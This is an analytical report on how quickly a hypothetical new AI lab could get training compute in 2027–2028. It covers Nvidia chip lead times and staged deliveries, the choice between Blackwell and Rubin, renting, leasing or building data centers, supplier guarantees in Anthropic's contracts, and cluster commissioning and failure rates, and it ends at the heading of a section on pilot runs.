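The wait for an H100 fell by more than half in a few months, so a lab ordering in February 2027 can't rely on a quote from the previous November. A lab planning that far ahead could plausibly face a wait of anywhere from three months to a year.

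### What a quoted wait leaves out

The November quotes apply only to new orders. Existing orders were still arriving as normal, according to eTeknix. The large cloud companies mostly receive chips that they reserved long before, so frequent deliveries to a company like Microsoft don't show that a newcomer could get chips easily.

A quoted lead time also doesn't show when a large order will be complete. The *Commercial Times*'s sources expected deliveries for most new projects from the previous two quarters to finish in the second or third quarter of 2027. Even an order placed at the beginning of June 2026 that finished arriving in April 2027 would have taken ten months, or 43 weeks, which is longer than the top of the quoted range. Large orders usually arrive in instalments, as Anthropic's leased TPUs do.

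### An order of 100,000 chips

Suppose the hypothetical lab orders 100,000 B300s on 1 February 2027, when it signs its contracts in the worked example. The first chips arrive after 30 weeks and the rest follow at a steady rate over three quarters, or 39 weeks. After *t* weeks, the share of the order that has arrived is

(*t* − 30) / 39,

for any *t* between 30 and 69. Half the chips have therefore arrived after 49.5 weeks and all of them after 69. The next table adds two months for installation and testing, as in the worked example, and compares the result with waits at the two ends of the quoted range. It assumes that a powered building is ready.

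| | 26-week wait | 30-week wait | 40-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chips arrive | 2 August 2027 | 30 August 2027 | 8 November 2027 |
| Half have arrived | mid-December 2027 | mid-January 2028 | late March 2028 |
| All have arrived | 1 May 2028 | 29 May 2028 | 7 August 2028 |
| Half are usable | mid-February 2028 | mid-March 2028 | late May 2028 |
| All are usable | early July 2028 | late July 2028 | early October 2028 |

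Spreading the delivery over three quarters adds 39 weeks before the last chip arrives, while the longest quoted wait is only 14 weeks longer than the shortest. A lab should therefore try to get delivery quantities and dates into the contract, since "three quarterly deliveries after 30 weeks" could mean that the chips arrive in weeks 30, 43 and 56, or in weeks 43, 56 and 69.

The lab can start training before all its chips arrive. In the worked example, its building is ready on 1 February 2028, when about 57,000 of the 100,000 chips have arrived. They are installed by 1 April. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 35 per cent utilization these chips would complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 129 days, on 8 August. If the lab waited for the whole cluster, the run would take only 74 days, but it would start in late July and finish around 10 October. Starting early finishes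 the model two months sooner, and the lab can use the later chips for experiments.

Slow delivery also makes the order easier to pay for. A server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026, according to etnet, so 100,000 chips would cost $6.9 billion, not counting the network between servers. That is more than a year's funding for the $5 billion lab. But if the lab pays on delivery, about $3.1 billion falls due in 2027 and $3.8 billion in 2028, which it could just about afford. However, suppliers may well ask a company without revenue for a deposit.

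The price could also be higher by then. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing increases in its own costs to honor orders it had already accepted, and that it plans new prices for its next fiscal year. Nvidia hasn't announced how large the increases will be or which products they will affect. The lab would place its order on the first day of that year, so it would probably pay the new prices.

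### A place in the queue

An order of this size is small for Nvidia. Spread over three quarters, it comes to about $2.3 billion a quarter, or 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-center business took in during the quarter ended October 2026. Nvidia could supply the chips if it wanted to, so the delivery date depends heavily on how much it wants the lab as a customer.

Nvidia has good reasons to put a newcomer near the back of the queue. The largest cloud companies accounted for 56 per cent of its data-center revenue that quarter. They buy every year and have buildings ready for the equipment. A new lab may order once and then run out of money, or be unable to install what it has bought.

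But Nvidia also has a reason to help some new companies, because several of its largest customers are designing chips that compete with its own. In July 2026 it introduced a scheme to supply AI cloud companies with equipment and financial support in return for a share of their revenue. 聯合新聞網's *輝達推全新算力方案 GB300需求有望再提升* lists start-ups and model developers among the intended users. According to Observer, by October Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements with specialist AI clouds, conditional on those companies finding finance and getting their equipment running. Nvidia had also guaranteed up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio that will serve OpenAI.

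It isn't public whether Nvidia delivers sooner to the companies it finances. It has an obvious motive to do so when it shares in the income from renting out the chips, which starts only once they are running. A new lab could reasonably plan on the lower end of the quoted range if Nvidia is an investor or guarantor, and on the upper end otherwise. Such support may become harder to get. Kress told investors in November that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future investments and guarantees.

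Places in the queue can also open suddenly. On 19 November 2026, new American rules began requiring licenses for deliveries of some advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chen's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Deliveries to Four Southeast Asian Countries*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to pause deliveries to the first four, and that sellers began looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s. A lab with cash and an empty data hall could have bought some of them immediately. A few thousand chips would be enough for its early experiments but far too few for the final run. The same rules would have stopped deliveries to a lab that had planned its data center in one of those countries.

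### Blackwell now or Rubin later

A lab that orders in early 2027 has to choose between Blackwell, which manufacturers know how to build, and Rubin, which is faster but has only just entered production. In spring 2026 TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end chip shipments for the year from 29 to 22 per cent, and raised Blackwell's from 61 to 71 per cent. Its reasons included the slow qualification of Rubin's new HBM4 memory, a change of network adapter, and higher demands on power supply and liquid cooling.

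On 15 November 2026, 聯合新聞網's *輝達 GB300 需求熱 零壹、無敵受惠* reported that volume shipments of Rubin racks had slipped and that the GB300 remained the main product. Two days later, Nvidia announced nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue in the platform's first quarter of production shipments, the fastest start in the company's history. Rubin made up a little under a fifth of data-center revenue that quarter. Both reports can be true, since a record launch may still fall short of the original plan. A new lab would also be behind the large cloud companies in the queue for Rubin racks.

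The case for waiting depends on the size of the run. Suppose the run would take *T* days on the current chip, and the same number of newer chips would complete it *k* times as fast. Waiting *D* extra days for the newer chips brings forward the end of the run only if

*D* < *T* (1 − 1/*k*).

If a training run would take 100 days on the chips available now, waiting up to 50 days for chips twice as fast would not delay the finish. No chip, however fast, would justify waiting more than 100 days, because the run could already have finished by then. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take 1,000 days on the same cluster, so the lab could wait up to 500 days for the faster chips. A lab with the smaller, fixed compute target should therefore usually take the first chips it can get, while a lab trying to match the frontier as it advances has much more to gain from waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

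A longer wait for chips does not delay the training run if another step takes even longer. In the worked example, the building opens a year after the lab signs its contracts, so Rubin chips that arrived within that year would not delay the run, even if Blackwell chips could have arrived months earlier.

Planning around Rubin Ultra, the version after that, would be riskier. Nvidia has scheduled it for 2027 and the following generation, Feynman, for 2028, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. But SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that the NVL144 rack, designed for Rubin Ultra, would slip to 2028. 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis 再爆料 NVL144機櫃延遲出貨* attributes the delay to a large circuit board in the middle of the rack that replaces more than 20,000 copper cables. SemiAnalysis thought a still larger system, which links eight racks with optical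 connections, might slip too. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nvidia's November schedule, because a chip can be ready before its rack.

A lab that takes Blackwell can estimate how soon its chips might become obsolete from how long earlier designs stayed in use at the frontier. Epoch AI measured this from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100, the median is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

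B300s first shipped in September 2025. The median of the five lifespans would take them to the summer of 2029, and the shortest only to the end of 2027. The lab's run would end in August 2028, when the design is 2.9 years old. That age is well within the median lifespan, but another year's delay would bring it close to the median.

Five designs are a small sample, and the method has biases in both directions. It excludes any chip that trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, so it may miss the designs with the longest lifespans. But companies often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the measured lifespans slightly too long. A chip remains useful for experiments after developers stop using it for the largest runs, so the lab wouldn't have to write off its Blackwell cluster in 2029.

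### Chips from other makers

Nvidia's queue matters less if a lab can use other accelerators. Google rents out its TPUs through its cloud and now also sells TPU systems. Observer reports that these sales contributed to the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon offers its Trainium chips mainly through its cloud. AMD sells to anyone, and in January 2026 Kao expected shipments of racks with AMD's MI400 chips to accelerate during the year. The article on Nvidia's NVL144 rack describes the rack's delay as good news for AMD and Google.

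Changing supplier doesn't avoid the memory shortage, because TPUs, Trainium and AMD's accelerators also use HBM. According to Barchart, Wedbush considers Nvidia the best placed company in the industry because it secured its memory for 2026, and probably for 2027, before its rivals did. If Wedbush is right, a competitor's chips could take at least as long to arrive as Nvidia's. The November report covers only Nvidia's products, so its figures don't show how long the wait is for a TPU or an MI400.

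Google and Amazon also need many of their chips for themselves and for Anthropic, in which both have invested. A newcomer that asks either for 100,000 chips again competes with customers the supplier has strong reasons to serve first.

Researchers who have worked only with Nvidia's software would need time to adapt their training code to other chips and make it run efficiently. The lab could do this on a few rented chips while it waits for its main delivery. If several of its founders come from Google, they may already know TPUs better than Nvidia's products, in which case the switch would take little work.

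Splitting the order between two makers would protect the lab against a long delay at one of them. But chips from different makers are hard to combine in one training run, because they need different software and the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Each half of the order would therefore have to be large enough for the run by itself, which is realistic for the $20 billion lab but probably too expensive for the $5 billion lab.

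## Renting, buying or building the capacity

A lab that orders 100,000 chips for itself may have to wait well over a year for the last of them. It can shorten the wait by using chips that another company has already ordered or installed. The lab has five main options: short-term rental, a multi-year contract with a cloud company, its own chips in leased space, its own data center, and part of a partner's existing cluster. These take anywhere from days to years.

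Oracle or SoftBank will own the hardware OpenAI uses at all seven American campuses of its Stargate project, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

### Epoch AI's table of lead times

The lead times that Epoch AI gave in its 2025 essay on slowing compute growth rest on the evidence in the last column below.

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Lead time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
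| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none | Cloud companies take reservations hours to days ahead |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year | Meta added 10,000 A100s in six months; H100s took tens of weeks |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | A typical range, with xAI's 122 days as the exception |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Two campuses; past American power plants took 2–6 years |
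| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | Machines take 12–18 months to arrive, then need installing |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About 3 years for TSMC's Arizona plant, plus permits |

The evidence for these construction times is thin. For very large data centers, the essay relies on its forecasts for two projects: two years for Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, and four or five for Meta's Hyperion. The text gives one to three years for such sites, but the table combines them with power plants and gives two to three. For power plants, Epoch AI chose the low end of the historical range because it thought demand from AI companies might remove some of the usual obstacles.

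The rental row is based on what customers could book without a long negotiation. Amazon let them reserve 512 GPUs for an initial two weeks, and Google let them reserve up to 1,024 TPUs.

The full table roughly fits the essay's rule of a year per tenfold increase. The wait rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps of 12 to 15 months each. But a new lab won't build a chip factory, and if the table stops at $30 billion and two to three years, there are three steps of 8 to 12 months each. Near its end, the essay uses a figure of eight months per step without explaining how that fits with the year it gave earlier.

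A lab with $20 billion is 0.6 of a tenfold step above a lab with $5 billion. It would therefore wait about seven months longer if each tenfold step adds a year, or about five months longer if each step adds eight months. The richer lab could avoid this extra wait by dividing its money among several suppliers who work at the same time, but it would then have trouble using all their sites for one training run.

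### What builders achieved in 2025 and 2026

The fastest builders have taken less time than the table predicts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives the full range in Epoch AI's data as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Colossus 2 was meant to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). A gigawatt costs about $50 billion. At a year per tenfold increase in cost, building it would take 3.2 years, close to the time for the slowest site in the data.

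Some of these dates are estimates. If Epoch AI can't tell when a building began to operate, it assumes 150 days after the roof was completed, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which leaves out the months spent finding land and power.

The essay's figure of two years is close for Abilene, where construction began in the second quarter of 2024. Four of the eight buildings were running by April 2026, and Epoch AI expected the rest by the third quarter. Hyperion now looks much faster than the essay expected. Epoch AI projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028, while the essay expected the site in late 2029 or 2030.

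A new lab doesn't need a whole campus, however. One Abilene building draws about 150 megawatts, slightly more than the 140 megawatts of GB300s that could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The time to the first building therefore matters more for the estimate than the time to the last. Two other Stargate sites in Texas, in Shackelford and Milam counties, broke ground in the third quarter of 2025. Their developers planned to hand over the first buildings in late 2026, 13 to 17 months after breaking ground, and Epoch AI doesn't expect either campus to be complete until the end of 2028.

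Handover of the site comes before the chips are installed. The worked example allows 12 months for a powered site, which is optimistic for a new building. If the site took 15 months from February 2027, the run would start in July 2028 instead of April.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) reports that satellite images showed possible delays at 40 per cent of AI data-center sites. The analytics company SynMax thought the Shackelford project might have one building by the end of 2026, but that 2027 was more realistic. The companies involved denied they were late. The disagreement is partly about whether the late-2026 date covers the entire project, as the article says, or only the first building, as Epoch AI says the developer stated.

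SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts. Large campuses took no longer to build than smaller facilities, and the median construction time was five months shorter than older planning models assumed. The fastest was a Meta project that housed its chips in climate-controlled tents while the permanent building was under construction, but Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average.

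SynMax's findings weaken Epoch AI's rule but don't refute it. The average project in the sample had only 65 megawatts, and 94 per cent of the projects were hyperscale campuses (built for the largest cloud companies), so there were few small projects for comparison. SynMax measured only construction, but the longest delays at large sites may come earlier, while developers look for power. SynMax also sells construction forecasts, so it has an interest in showing that older forecasts are wrong.

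Many announced sites do not reach that stage on time. Developers once said they would open nearly 600 American projects in 2026, totalling over 30 gigawatts. By April, SynMax considered about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, likely to open that year. TechSpot (2026) cites a separate count by the research company Sightline Climate, in which developers had promised at least 16 gigawatts for 2026 and were building only about 5. Both counts suggest that about a third of the announced capacity was on course. A lab that signs for space in a planned building should therefore doubt the opening date until it has seen construction and a secure power supply.

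### What holds up a site

Electrical power causes the most trouble. A large site has to join a queue for a grid connection, and the grid operator may have to strengthen its lines first. Archdesk, a construction software vendor, cites estimates by the property firm JLL of waits of about 8 years for a new 50-megawatt facility in London and 10 years in Amsterdam. These figures are second-hand and cover two crowded cities, but if the lab faced a wait nearly that long, a new connection would come too late and the lab would have to take over an existing one.

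In June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Reform may eventually shorten the connection queues, but probably not in time for a site that has to open in early 2028.

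Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate campuses will use on-site natural gas plants, which Epoch AI thinks will save time but cost more. But gas turbines are also scarce. SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*, a Czech report on Anthropic's prospectus, says that some developers have turned to gas engines or to simpler, less efficient turbines. The prospectus warns that sites without a secure gas supply and a pipeline to carry it may open late or not at all.

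A site with enough power still needs transformers, which convert it to a voltage the equipment can use, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Sightline Climate names power and electrical equipment as the two main causes of delay in 2026. Cooling can also delay an opening, because the newest racks need liquid cooling. At least six Stargate campuses will use closed-loop cooling, which doesn't evaporate water. It costs more but may reduce local opposition.

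That opposition now affects permits. New York has paused state permits for large new facilities, and residents across the country have blocked dozens of proposed sites. A project with a permit may still be held up. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that Oracle declared force majeure (a legal claim that events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract) at a New Mexico campus for OpenAI, after environmental groups and regulatory setbacks complicated its efforts to secure power. Builders were already laying foundations there earlier in the year, according to Epoch AI.

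### How far ahead Anthropic buys

Anthropic deals with these delays by buying capacity early. In its prospectus, the company attributes the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. If the hypothetical lab signed on 1 February 2027 and waited as long, its capacity would arrive between February and August 2028. The cluster in the worked example is ready on 1 April 2028, toward the early end of that range.

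The next table shows when several of Anthropic's contracts became public or were reported, and when their first capacity was due.

| Supplier | Contract public | First capacity | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (existing cluster) | May 2026 | May 2026 | under 1 |
| Fluidstack (new data centers) | November 2025 | during 2026 | 2–13 |
| AMD (MI450 chips) | July 2026 | first half of 2027 | 6–11 |
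| Nscale (Vera Rubin chips) | August 2026 | late 2027 | 14–16 |

The true intervals are somewhat longer because negotiations came first. The Fluidstack date also comes from the original announcement, which Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reported. The Fluidstack sites are in Texas and New York. Anthropic has reserved another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

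Buying capacity early is expensive if demand falls short. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. By November 2026 its commitments of all kinds had reached about $900 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). But a company that buys too little has to pay the higher short-term prices.

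A new lab has no earlier orders to draw on, so it can't copy this strategy in its first year, but it can take over capacity that someone else ordered.

### A cluster that changed users

The clearest example is Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX in May 2026. Anthropic announced on 6 May that it had signed for all the capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis, with over 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs available "within the month". SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison, dates its agreements with Anthropic to May, so the companies must have signed the first one between 1 and 6 May.

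Anthropic's capacity grew in stages. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. On 20 May the companies extended the deal to GB200 chips in Colossus 2, which Anthropic planned to add throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). They amended the deal further until October. The monthly fee was initially set at $1.25 billion and will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

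The deal was quick because the building, power supply and chips were already in place. The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска* reports, citing Reuters, that SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2 and no longer needed the older cluster. A lab can't schedule spare capacity like this because it depends on another company's plans. But Anthropic isn't the only lab to have found some, since the much smaller Reflection AI also rents capacity on the Colossus 2 campus.

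A cluster of 220,000 chips as fast as H100s would complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 76 days. A lab that found a similar cluster could have enough computing power for its target within weeks of being funded, long before its researchers were ready to use it.

The lab would pay a lot for that speed. The next table shows the yearly price per unit of electrical capacity for three contracts, including IREN's five-year contract with Nvidia from May.

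| Contract | Minimum term | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| IREN, Blackwell chips | 5 years | $11 million |
| Nscale, Vera Rubin chips | about 6 years | $16 million |
| SpaceX, original fee | months | at most $50 million |

The SpaceX figure is an upper limit because the fee also covers chips in Colossus 2, whose power isn't included in the 300 megawatts. The contracts also cover different chips, and Vera Rubin does more computation per megawatt than the H100s xAI first installed in Colossus 1. Still, $50 million matches the low end of Jensen Huang's estimate for building a megawatt of data center. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October that new deployments were earning back their cost in less than a year.

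Another estimate, from Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, is that SpaceX recovers its costs in under a month. It uses a figure of $2.7 million per megawatt from an early draft of the prospectus. That figure can't include the chips, because a megawatt supports about 480 GB300s, which would cost $33 million at the April price of B300 servers. Johnsen's figure is more believable, and it means that a customer who stays for more than a year could pay more than the cluster cost.

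The short term is also a risk for the lab. In late May Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice. He said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). Under the amended agreements, the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. Ninety days is shorter than the 100-day run in the baseline, so a lab on these terms could lose its cluster during training. It should insist on a fixed term that covers the whole run and some months of delay.

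### What suppliers ask of a young company

A supplier that builds or reserves capacity for a new lab risks being left with it if the lab fails. The supplier can protect itself by requiring minimum payments, a guarantee from a third party, or a share in the lab.

Minimum payments are the most common protection in Anthropic's contracts. If Anthropic uses less than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it owes the difference. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, says that Anthropic either can't cancel or must pay for about 80 per cent of the $518 billion regardless of use. Anthropic can leave the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft fails to deliver part of the capacity, or seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

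Contracts with specialist AI clouds are somewhat more favorable to the customer. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that Anthropic has accepted after delivery, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses certain delivery or availability targets. Either Anthropic or Lambda can end $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion contract if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time. That clause protects Anthropic's money, but it also shows that a lab can sign for capacity before the provider has secured a building for it. A new lab should ask to pay only on acceptance and to be able to leave if delivery is late, though it has far less bargaining power than Anthropic.

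Even Anthropic needs guarantees to satisfy lenders. It had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In October's $63 billion deal, Broadcom promised lenders that if Anthropic defaulted and the equipment sold for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom would pay the difference. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion. It also quotes the ratings agency KBRA, which considers TPUs harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them. Lenders might therefore ask a new lab for a smaller guarantee if it chose Nvidia's chips.

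A bank can fill the same role as Broadcom. Volta Infra Holdings, a start-up founded in January 2026, agreed in August to supply Anthropic with capacity from a data center in Norway for $10 billion over six years. Forkast reports that J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if its client doesn't. The start-up was the supplier in this deal, but suppliers can ask customers for the same protection.

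If the hypothetical lab signed a six-year contract for 140 megawatts at Nscale's price, it would owe $2.3 billion a year, or $13.7 billion in total. A letter of credit in the same proportion as Volta's would be $1.8 billion. A bank might well want that sum in cash as security, which would tie up more than a third of the smaller lab's first-year budget. Suppliers may also ask for a deposit, but there appears to be no public figure for what a new lab has had to pay.

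A supplier can also lend to a lab in return for the chance to own shares in it. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can pay part of its Broadcom leases with convertible notes at 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15 per cent below the market price. A lab with no revenue would probably face terms closer to those that apply after a missed target.

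Large cloud companies may also be reluctant to sell capacity to a lab they see as a competitor. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing reports about the leaked filing, says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and that it has struggled to get enough capacity from them. But rivalry hasn't stopped them from selling, since all three have signed enormous contracts with Anthropic. A new lab is less of a threat but also a less reliable customer, and reliability probably matters more.

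### Choosing a route

This table compares the routes for a lab that needs 140 megawatts for the baseline run. For routes where the lab uses its own chips, the wait times assume the 30-week delivery and three quarters of instalments from the previous section.

| Route | Wait | Cost of 140 megawatts | Largest practical scale | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rental | days | about $6 billion a year at November rents | about 1,000 chips at short notice | price rises, no capacity |
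| Partner's existing cluster | weeks | up to $7 billion a year | 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 | the owner takes it back |
| Multi-year cloud contract | 12–18 months, less in an existing hall | $1.6–2.3 billion a year | 460 megawatts in the Nscale deal | payments outlast the lab's money |
| Own chips in leased space | 9 months for the first, 18 for the last | about $5.6 billion at once, plus rent | limited by the available halls | late chips, loss of value |
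| Own data center | 15–19 months after groundbreaking for the first building | $7–8 billion at once | over a gigawatt | power, permits |

Short-term rental is the sensible choice for early experiments, whatever the lab does later. The short-term rental cost in the table is hypothetical, since nobody could assemble 66,000 chips that way.

For the final run, the $5 billion lab should probably look first for a multi-year contract. This would cost $2.3 billion a year, leaving more than half of the lab's budget for other compute, and the lab wouldn't have to find billions in advance. The contract suits a lab whose investors have promised several years of funding. If they have promised only two years, a shorter contract is safer, despite the higher price.

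Buying chips for leased space makes sense for a lab that has the cash, expects to use the chips for at least three years and can find a hall with power. Anthropic is moving partly in this direction with Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips itself and partners provide the site, power and operation. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026. An existing hall may save little time, though, because it would take 13 months for half of a 100,000-chip order to become usable, and a fast builder might finish a new building by then.

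Renting a partner's cluster is worth the price when the lab is ready to train but has no other hardware to use. At SpaceX's original rate, the $5 billion lab could afford a third of the capacity, or about 73,000 GPUs, for a year. The baseline run would take seven and a half months on those GPUs and use up most of the budget. The $20 billion lab could afford the whole cluster at $15 billion a year, but it would get far more for its money by renting such a cluster for six months and then moving to cheaper capacity under a longer contract.

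Building is too slow for a first run unless the lab already has a site with power. It makes sense for a lab that wants to keep up with the largest runs for years. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days needs about 1.4 gigawatts of GB300s, which would cost $23 billion a year at Nscale's price per megawatt, more than even the richer lab has. Vera Rubin chips would need less power, which might bring the cost within that lab's budget, but it would still need a site larger than any in the contracts compared here.

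## Starting the cluster, pilot runs and the run itself

A lab with chips in a powered building still can't begin a 100-day training run immediately. The worked example allows two months for installing and testing the cluster, nine for research preparation and four for the run. These figures are illustrative, but labs and cluster operators have published enough about their own experience to check them.

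### Commissioning the cluster

Technicians first connect the servers, install matching versions of firmware and drivers, and run the chips at full load so that weak parts fail early (a *burn-in*). They then test the network, starting with small groups of servers. Because the chips work in step, one bad cable can delay thousands of them.

Small tests miss some problems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s on which several companies in South Korea trained a model called Solar Open in late 2025. Tests on two to four servers ran normally, but with 60 servers the shared storage became a bottleneck. At one point, the data took more than eight hours to load before training could begin. Going from 16 servers to 60 also cut the training speed by 22 per cent until engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips. Three of the 63 servers accounted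 for over half of the times operators took a server out of use.

Commissioning takes longer when the chip design is new. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that nobody had completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 racks. The copper connections inside the rack were unreliable even after a long burn-in, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults. Arcee AI, an American start-up, had milder trouble when it trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 B300s. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), chips failed intermittently, though firmware updates reduced the problem. Early versions of the training software didn't fully support the B300 and later ones ran slowly on it, so engineers had to search for a version that worked.

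Such problems can take months to reduce. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a new accelerator platform, the longest time a large job of up to 2,048 chips ran without failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, as engineers automated the detection and replacement of faulty machines. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how a small team went from bare servers to a trained model in a few months. Two months is therefore a fair allowance for an experienced operator with a mature design, and about four months for a first-time operator with a new design.

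By early 2028 the B300 will be more than two years old, which is an advantage over Rubin. But *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (August 2026) said there was still little public experience of operating the chip.

A cluster that runs reliably may still run slowly. On one benchmark with 128 H100s, Patel and Nishball found that better software alone raised utilization from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024. Arcee's figures suggest that its B300s averaged only about a tenth of their 16-bit peak while pretraining Trinity Large. The model has 13 billion active parameters, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate is low partly because the FLOP formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, and partly because a model that uses so few of its parameters at a time is hard to run efficiently. Still, a lab that achieved 10 per cent instead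 of the assumed 35 would need three and a half times as long for its run.

### Failures during the run

Chips and cables keep failing after commissioning. When one does, the whole job usually stops and restarts from the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's state. The next table compares four cases. The figures for OPT-175B, a Meta model from 2022, come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Those for Meta's more recent job come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), and the conversion assumes eight chips per server.

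| Training job | Chips | Failures | Per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | over 105 restarts in about 60 days | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | 0.5 |
| Recent Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.3 |
| Solar Open | 504 B200s | 17 in 55 days | 0.6 |

Meta lost 56 per cent of the training time for OPT-175B to failures, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). With practice, it cut this loss to less than 10 per cent for Llama 3. Hardware caused about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run, but Meta lost little time because software handled all but three of the interruptions without much human help. A new lab can hire people with this experience, but it also has to build or buy the software.

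The 100-day version of the baseline run, on 73,000 B200s, would stop every 42 minutes at Llama 3's failure rate and every 32 minutes at Solar Open's. Larger clusters also take longer to restart. With about 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to recover from each one, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. The failure rate per chip was nearly three times that of the 32,000-chip job, so a lab can't safely extrapolate its failure rate from a smaller cluster.

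Their remedy is to divide the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80 per cent. They found no significant harm to the model, but they checked for this on only 256 chips.

For Llama 3, Meta achieved about 41 per cent utilization while the job was running. Subtracting a tenth for failures leaves 37 per cent, close to the 35 per cent assumed for the baseline run. If the lab also reached 41 per cent but trained only 44 per cent of the time, its 100-day run would take 194 days, or 107 days if it trained 80 per cent of the time.

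Some faults slow the job without stopping it. Network slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to a study that *MCCL* (2026) cites. Other faults corrupt the arithmetic without any error message. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days.

The lab also needs spare chips. *What Infra does it take to train llama405b* cites Imbue's advice to keep 10 to 20 per cent more GPUs than the run needs, while the Solar Open cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use. A 10 per cent reserve for 73,000 B200s would cost about $0.5 billion at the April price of B300 servers. A very large cluster can probably keep a smaller share of its chips in reserve, because a few extra failures would use up less of that reserve.

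### Pilot runs and research preparation

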